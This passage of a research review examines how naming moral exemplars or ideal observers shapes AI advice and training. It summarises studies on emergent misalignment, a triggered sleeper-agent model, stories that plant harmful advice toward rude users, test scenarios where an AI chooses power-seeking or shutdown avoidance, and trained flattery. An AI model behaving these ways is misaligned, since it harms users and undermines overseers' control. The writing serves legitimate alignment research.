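An experiment in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much the form of a question can matter in a case close to the son's. Researchers gave six models short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity. The fraud ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000, and in some versions the culprit was the witness's parent.

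Each scenario ended with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Each combination of question, severity and relationship had 27 prompts, for a total of 1,296. The models, which included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer among the strongest.

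On average, the models said that reporting was right more than 90% of the time, and that they would report at a similarly high rate. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. For all three questions, the models answered "yes" more often when the crime was more serious and less often when the relationship was closer, but their predictions about people changed the most. Their reasons also differed between questions. For example, o3-mini said it was right to report a burglary by the witness's best friend because personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act, but it predicted that loyalty would keep people from reporting it.

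The researchers conclude that the models can represent the pull of loyalty but set it aside when they decide for themselves. The wording of the scenarios suggests another explanation. The culprit is "their parent", meaning the witness's parent, but the model is then asked whether "you" report the crime. The model is not the culprit's child, so it has no family loyalty to set aside. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to this question only 82% of the time, compared with over 99% for the other two questions. The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions, so confusion over "you" may have caused some of the unusable answers.

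The study also doesn't show that the predictions about people are correct. Four annotators assessed 80 of the scenarios, but they judged whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people do report it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers ran each prompt three times or once.

The gap between what models called right and what they predicted people would do did not always run in the same direction. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One version predicted that people would report 75% of the time but called reporting right only 58% of the time. Two others predicted that people would report only 13% and 11% of the time, but when asked what they would do themselves, they chose to report 61% and 53% of the time. Both called reporting right more often than they chose it, so their choices did not fully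 match their answers about what was right.

None of the prompts named an exemplar or described an ideal observer, so the implications for either wording are indirect. "What would Confucius do?" is worded as a request for a prediction, but the person asking usually wants a verdict. A model may answer as if Confucius does whatever is right, which makes the prediction and the verdict the same. It may instead predict his behavior as it would an ordinary person's, allowing for loyalty and weakness. Describing an observer as "otherwise normal" could also lead the model to predict what normal people do. A prompt writer who wants a recommendation should ask what the figure would *advise*, and could run the same case with "do" and "approve of" to see whether the verb changes the answer.

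The high rates of reporting are also evidence against the suggestion that a preference for inaction would lead models to recommend silence about the father. At least in these scenarios, models seem to favour reporting by default, so "Answer as Confucius would" has to override that default for the model to agree with the sheep passage.

### Checking the answer to a new case

To answer as Confucius about embryos, a model needs an assumption about what he would know. He would need some genetics, and perhaps evidence about how children fare when their parents have chosen them for particular traits. It is hard to say how much else to update. If he learns modern biology, he should probably also learn that women are as capable as men, which might alter his view of the family. A Confucius with all modern knowledge and his errors corrected would be close to an ideal observer who cares a great deal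 about parents and children. The prompt writer can decide how far to go, for example by writing "Assume that Confucius knows what doctors know today but has not changed his mind about what children owe their parents."

She can then test the model on a case where Confucius's answer is on record. The sheep passage is in the model's training data, so she should disguise it, perhaps by turning the sheep into a delivery van and the Lord of She into a mayor who boasts about an honest resident. If the model, answering as Confucius, now praises the son who testified, its earlier answer probably came from recalling the passage rather than applying a principle. Failing would be a good reason to distrust the model, though passing wouldn't prove that it is right about embryos.

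An ideal observer has never judged a case, so the prompt writer has no past judgements to disguise and test the model on. She could use questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether slavery is wrong, but a model would probably pass those under almost any wording of the prompt. She can also check whether the model has its facts right and whether it gives the same answer when she changes irrelevant details. If it then approves of selecting embryos for intelligence, she can compare that verdict with her own judgement, but she cannot look up what the observer thinks.

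## When the same wording is used to train a model

A developer cannot undo a trained habit as easily as a user can reword a prompt, so a difference between two wordings that seems small in a single reply could matter more in training. Training could also remove the difference.

Martin Kolář's *Emergent Alignment* comes closest to a direct comparison. A model reviewed its own answers using one of four questions, including one about the teachings of Jesus and one about an unnamed "reasonable person". Kolář concluded that the choice of question had a negligible effect.

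### How the model reviewed its answers

Kolář wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause. He fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion adjustable numbers, to hack code. During this training he added a review:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which the training does not change, reads the question and the answer. It classifies the answer with one word, such as "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical".
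3. If the answer fails, another prompt asks for a better answer that meets the same standard.
4. The training makes the better answer more likely and the failed answer less likely.

The last step uses a method called *direct preference optimization*. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The preference loss, which the training tries to reduce, is

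−log σ(β × (r for the better answer − r for the failed answer))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more than the frozen copy did. Kolář added one tenth of this loss to the ordinary loss for the coding task. The model learned to hack code about as well as it did without the review, but its answers to other questions did not deteriorate.

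The moral wording is used twice in this process, once when the copy classifies answers as failed and once in the second prompt, to get a replacement. Kolář also tried training without any failed answers, but that did not work. The four versions defined failure as follows.

| Standard | An answer fails if it |
|---|---|
| The three laws of robotics, by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov | breaks a law. Robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people, and must protect themselves, with earlier laws taking priority |
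| The same laws with a "zeroth law" | breaks one of those laws, or harms humanity as a whole |
| "What would Jesus do?" | promotes harm, hatred, pride or selfishness |
| The reasonable person | suggests negligence, recklessness or illegal acts |

The reasonable person is a standard from the common law. In Kolář's prompt, he acts with ordinary prudence, follows the law, avoids negligence and considers the safety of others. Like an ideal observer, he has no name and is defined only by a list of properties. But he knows no more than an ordinary person, and the prompt does not require him to be impartial.

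### Why the four questions may look alike

The scoring makes differences between the questions hard to see. A larger Qwen model judged the answers to 24 harmless questions, each of which Kolář asked 100 times at every check. A model protected by his method scored 91 out of 100, and a model with no protection scored 85. He noticed that the judge gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with, even when a human reader would find nothing misaligned in them. The review's whole benefit of six points was therefore about as large as the judge's penalty for disagreement. A question that gave only half the protection would lower the score by about three points. Kolář shows the comparison of the four questions in a graph and gives no numbers for it in the text.

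The test questions are a bigger problem. Emergent misalignment produces answers that encourage people to hurt themselves or others, which all four standards condemn. The standards could easily disagree about the son whose father steals from his employer. The reasonable-person prompt calls for "strict adherence to the law", which might favour reporting the theft, while the Jesus prompt calls for mercy and care for the vulnerable. Asimov's first law forbids letting a human being come to harm through inaction, but both the father and the suspected colleague could come to harm. Unless an experiment includes such cases, it can't show that the four questions teach the same morality, though it can show that each one keeps a model from becoming malicious.

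It is also unclear how much the name "Jesus" contributed, because the frozen copy could have applied the virtues listed with it and ignored the name. All four prompts for replacement answers tell the model not to refuse and not to mention the standard it is following, which would make their results more alike.

The frozen copy may also have applied much the same standard regardless of the question. Kolář argues that if the original model is ethical, the model it helps train will be too. On this view, most of the moral content comes from the original model, and the question only prompts it to check. This would fit the finding that models gave encyclopedia articles nearly the same neutrality ratings with or without a definition of neutrality. Kolář could test it by adding a fifth condition that asks only "Is this answer ethical?" If that worked as well as the other four, neither the name nor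 the properties would explain the results.

The experiment used one small model and a judge from the same model family, and it had no condition with a fully informed and impartial observer. A developer who only wants to stop a model from turning malicious can reasonably choose any of these four questions, but the experiment doesn't show that names and descriptions have the same effect in training.

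Another of Kolář's experiments shows that, whatever the wording, a review can correct bad behaviour only if it appears in the answers being reviewed. He used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger activates its bad behaviour. The review found nothing to correct before the trigger, but detected and corrected the bad behaviour after it. A trained "Luther" could cause similar trouble, because if none of the training questions mentions Jews, a reviewer who asks what Jesus would do will never see the answers that most need correcting.

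### Habits that pass from characters to the Assistant

Developers can also train a model on stories about an exemplar instead of having it grade answers. *Story Imprinting* tested how characters in stories influence the Assistant. The characters were invented people rather than moral exemplars, but the method shows which kinds of character have the most influence.

In the main experiment, the researchers used stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The habits are deliberately pointless, because a model that starts mentioning bees in an ordinary chat can only have learned it from the stories. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, on 4,000 stories of each kind, and repeated the experiment with the habits swapped in case bees were easier to learn than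 crows. Another model then chatted with the Assistant and told it not to do something.

The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the other characters were polite but asked for help instead of giving it, the rates were closer, at about 30% and 20%. The researchers call this the *affinity effect*, meaning that the Assistant is more likely to pick up habits from characters who resemble it.

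They then used the effect to find out what else the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories with a blank for a university's name on items such as a helper's cup or sweatshirt. They filled the blank with an elite university, such as Stanford or MIT, in some stories and with a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa, in others. The stories were otherwise alike. After training on them, GPT-4.1 showed the elite helpers' habit 49.6% of the time and the other helpers' habit 21.7% of the time.

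This is surprising, since developers don't train the Assistant to say it went to Yale. The researchers suggest it may resemble graduates of elite universities only incidentally, because it knows a lot about technical subjects. Post-training may also have favoured such a character because it performed better.

Another experiment is closer to moral advice. In 6,000 stories, characters argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. The researchers varied which side was associated with elite universities, then asked GPT-4.1 about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities. The table shows how often the model favoured future generations.

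| Training | Open questions | Choice of charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |

The model moved towards the elite characters' view on both tests. On the open questions, it moved far only when those characters favoured the future, and on the charities, only when they favoured the present. Training on the debate with universities assigned at random made the model choose future-focused charities 53 percentage points more often, about twice the gap between the two elite conditions. A developer who trains a model on stories about a wise judge may therefore change its opinions just by choosing what the characters discuss.

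Another explanation is that the model gives more weight to prestigious people, whether or not it resembles them. The researchers doubt this because an earlier study found that a source's credibility had little effect on what models learned to treat as true. But that study did not set two sides against each other, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Exemplars who are unlike the Assistant

If the affinity effect extends to moral exemplars, stories about some will influence the Assistant more than stories about others. Luther's insults make him more like the dismissive characters. Leopold Socha showed courage but is not known for giving advice. Confucius is harder to place, because he sounds archaic but spends much of the *Analects* answering students' questions, as the helpful characters did.

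An ideal observer would probably influence the Assistant more than any named exemplar, because a calm, well-informed judge who gives balanced advice is close to what developers already want the Assistant to be. This helps if the stories portray the observer well, but the Assistant might take on his faults just as readily. None of this has direct support yet, since the experiments compared tones of voice, roles and universities rather than moral exemplars such as Confucius and Luther.

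The models in *Story Imprinting* learned both habits and linked each to a type of character, which is why an unhelpful persona showed the unhelpful characters' habit. Similarly, training on stories about an exemplar unlike the Assistant, such as Luther, might leave the Assistant much as it was but change how the model responds when someone asks it to answer as Luther. A developer who tested only the Assistant could miss that change.

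A story also conveys more than its characters say. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on stories whose characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested either pleasure or dislike. When offered a choice between spreadsheet work and comforting someone, the trained model chose spreadsheets 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like the work and 16% if they had seemed to dislike it. Victor Hugo's bishop lies to the police to protect a thief. A model might learn something different from that scene if the narrator made the bishop look ashamed, even if his words stayed the same.

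Conduct that appears in only a few training stories can still affect the model. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, and in 100 of them a helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Even if most stories in a collection about Luther show him being kind, a developer can't assume that the ones in which he attacks opponents are harmless.

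These stories were short and artificial, and real training mixes stories with a great deal of other text. When the researchers mixed these stories with text like that used in pre-training, the characters influenced a base model much less.

### An invented name without a history

A developer could also invent an exemplar instead of choosing one from history. In *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum, Roger Dearnaley proposes collecting fiction about AI systems that behave well and training models on it. A model trained on the stories could then follow the whole pattern of behavior when given a very short prompt. "Answer as Confucius" has the same advantage over a list of properties, but with an invented character, the developer chooses what the training text contains about the character.

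Dearnaley thinks the characters have to be fictional for now. A well-behaved AI would be far more selfless than people, because evolution gave people interests of their own. No advanced AI of this kind exists yet to write about.

He has a point about selflessness, but a character who never feels tempted may be a poor guide for a model that sometimes goes wrong. The same problem arises with the liar who keeps a list of her lies. Stories in which the AI notices its own mistake and reports it would be more useful. It also isn't clear that the characters need to be AI systems. In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people did.

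*Alignment Pretraining* (Geodesic Research, 2026) tested a version of the idea. Its main study examined the *alignment prior*, the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona. The researchers suspected that models behave badly as AI systems partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was wrong but would help an AI to gain power, avoid being shut down or pursue some other goal.

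After identical post-training, an ordinary model with no system prompt chose the wrong action 46% of the time. A model that had read extra documents about AI systems choosing badly did so 60% of the time. The rate was 35% for a third model, whose training data excluded most ordinary text about AI and included added documents about AI systems choosing well. The AI systems in these documents often see the appeal of the wrong action before they reject it, like the characters Dearnaley's critics might prefer.

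In a side experiment, the researchers gave a model a new symbol as the name of an invented kind of being. The symbol appeared only in about forty thousand stories, set in places from ancient Egypt to Song-dynasty China, which portrayed these beings as benevolent and almost angelic. When the researchers then told the model that it was one of these beings, it chose the wrong action somewhat less often than the ordinary model did.

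An invented name like this avoids the problem with naming Luther, because the training text contains no earlier record of the character. The stories also described a whole character, not just one habit as in the experiment where a model learned that an AI called Pangolin answers in German.

However, the stories worked less well than the documents about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests this may be because the documents were denser. One of the researchers estimated that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the beings should behave. The tentative lesson was that plain, repetitive statements that these beings are always good might teach the character better than fiction.

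The evidence for this lesson is thin because the two sets of texts differed in more than style. The dense documents were about AI systems, not the invented beings, so nobody compared stories and plain statements about the same character. A commenter also suspected that the documents worked so well because they resembled the test questions. The researchers had written the documents about the scenarios in 2,671 of the 4,174 questions. They kept the other 1,503 questions out of the documents to check for this, but the comparison with the stories is still unfair because the stories were not about the scenarios the documents covered.

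*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes adding short reflections about values to about 10% of the documents in a model's pre-training text. It reports that the model later applied these values even when post-training had left them out. A developer could do something similar with a moral exemplar, for instance by adding a comment on what Confucius might have thought of an event in the news. The training text would then contain the developer's own interpretation of Confucius.

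Telling a model that it is an angelic being also gives it false information, which could confuse it about its own situation. A description such as "a calm and impartial adviser" avoids this problem, as long as the model can be calm and impartial.

### Describing a character or giving it rules

A developer who wants an impartial model can write "I give everyone's interests equal weight" or "When people's interests conflict, I list each person's interests before I answer." The first describes who the model is, and the second what it should do. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared these two styles in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* for a different trait, caution about money and other resources. They hope that a cautious AI with bad aims would accept modest pay for cooperating with people rather than risk a rebellion.

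The trait has a precise definition, which makes it easier to test than impartiality. A gain of x dollars has the value

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and the model should choose the option with the highest average value. Under this formula, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, so the model should prefer a certain $40. But it should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5, because the aim is moderate caution.

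Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve constitutions, six as descriptions and six as rules. One description begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The corresponding rule begins "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control" and specifies how to value each additional unit. During training, a model answered open questions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, and training brought the model's word choices closer to the teacher's. The tests then used numerical gambles, a format excluded from the training questions.

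The table shows how often three of the models chose the gamble that fits the formula. Each figure for a trained model is an average over six constitutions and three levels of stakes.

| Model | Before training | Trained on rules | Trained on descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 30% | 34% |

Descriptions did better than rules on all three models, and Dhoot and colleagues report an especially large advantage on a fourth, Gemma 4 31B. They explain this with the persona selection model, under which a description such as "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the whole character, whereas a rule concerns only the situation it mentions.

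The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. Both styles contain the same formula, and even the descriptive constitutions include an instruction to write out the calculation before choosing. Each constitution also had only one training run per model. But the difference went in the same direction on four models, and a descriptive constitution did best on each.

The choice of model mattered far more than the style. With the right constitution in the prompt, all four models chose the correct gamble about 85% of the time or more. After training, the best version of Gemma 4 31B still did so 91% of the time without the prompt, but the best version of Qwen3.8-27B did so only 39% of the time. A wording that works well in a prompt can therefore fail as a training target, so a developer who likes the results of prompting a model with "Answer as an ideal observer" still has to check that training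 on it works too.

"I judge as Confucius would" and "I am impartial and well informed" both describe a character, so these results don't favour exemplars over ideal observers. They suggest caution about moving explicit instructions from a prompt into training. "Name the facts you would need" may improve one reply to the son, but a model trained on it might learn it only as a rule for questions like his. Adding worked examples to the constitutions also usually made the results worse, so adding a list of Confucius's verdicts to a description of him may not improve it. Those examples were gambles, though, and moral cases may be different.

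One of the control constitutions had nothing to do with gambling and described the curator of a small mineral museum, who labels every specimen honestly and admits his mistakes. After training on this character, Gemma 4 12B chose the cautious option 22% of the time, compared with 10% before training and 13% after training on a risk-neutral constitution. The two Qwen models barely changed. Each result comes from a single run, so the rise on Gemma could be chance, but the model may also associate being a careful curator with being careful with money.

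Training for the intended trait also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards over later ones, although this was not in the constitutions. A description that seems complete to its author can bring in other traits through training, much as a name can.

### Predicting how far a trained trait spreads

A developer who trains a model on Confucian answers about families may want to know whether it will also give Confucian answers about office email. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how to predict this kind of transfer. They trained five models to show one of two bad traits, unsafe advice or excessive flattery, on a single subject such as medicine. They then measured how often the trait appeared on that subject and on others, such as cooking or home repairs.

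The two rates followed a simple relationship after a *probit* transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The relationship is then a straight line:

position on the new subject ≈ a + b × position on the trained subject

The slope b measures how much the trait strengthens on the new subject as it strengthens on the trained one. Two invented lines illustrate this.

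| Rate on the trained subject | Rate on the new subject if a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 | Rate on the new subject if a = 0 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 84% | 50% | 84% |
| 98% | 70% | 98% |

A line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted to a pair of subjects described different models and training settings well. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, it explained 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model they had left out of the fitting were less accurate, typically explaining 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice.

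Most changes to the training affected how much of the trait a model learned, but not the slope relating the trait on new subjects to the trait on the original one. Training for less time, for example, reduced the trait on new subjects mainly because the model had learned less of it on the original subject. Training only the last few layers of the network lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for flattery, which appeared on new subjects about as often as on the trained one.

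Mukherjee and colleagues tested only two traits, both of them bad, so it is unknown whether loyalty or impartiality would follow such a line. If they do, the difference between flattery and unsafe advice suggests that when a model is trained on an exemplar, the parts of the exemplar's character might not spread together. A model trained on Confucius's advice about fathers and sons could start to sound like Confucius on every subject but apply his views on loyalty only to family cases.

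A developer could measure this directly by training several versions of a model on Confucian answers about family disputes, for different lengths of time, and then asking each version about email monitoring and embryo selection. The developer would count separately how often each version adopts Confucius's manner and how often it gives a reason Confucius could have accepted. For an ideal observer, the developer would count how often each version uses a measured tone and how often it gives equal attention to everyone's interests. Sturgeon and colleagues found that character training changed what a model would defend under pressure much more than a prompt did, so the developer should also object to each answer and record whether the model abandons the style or the reasoning.
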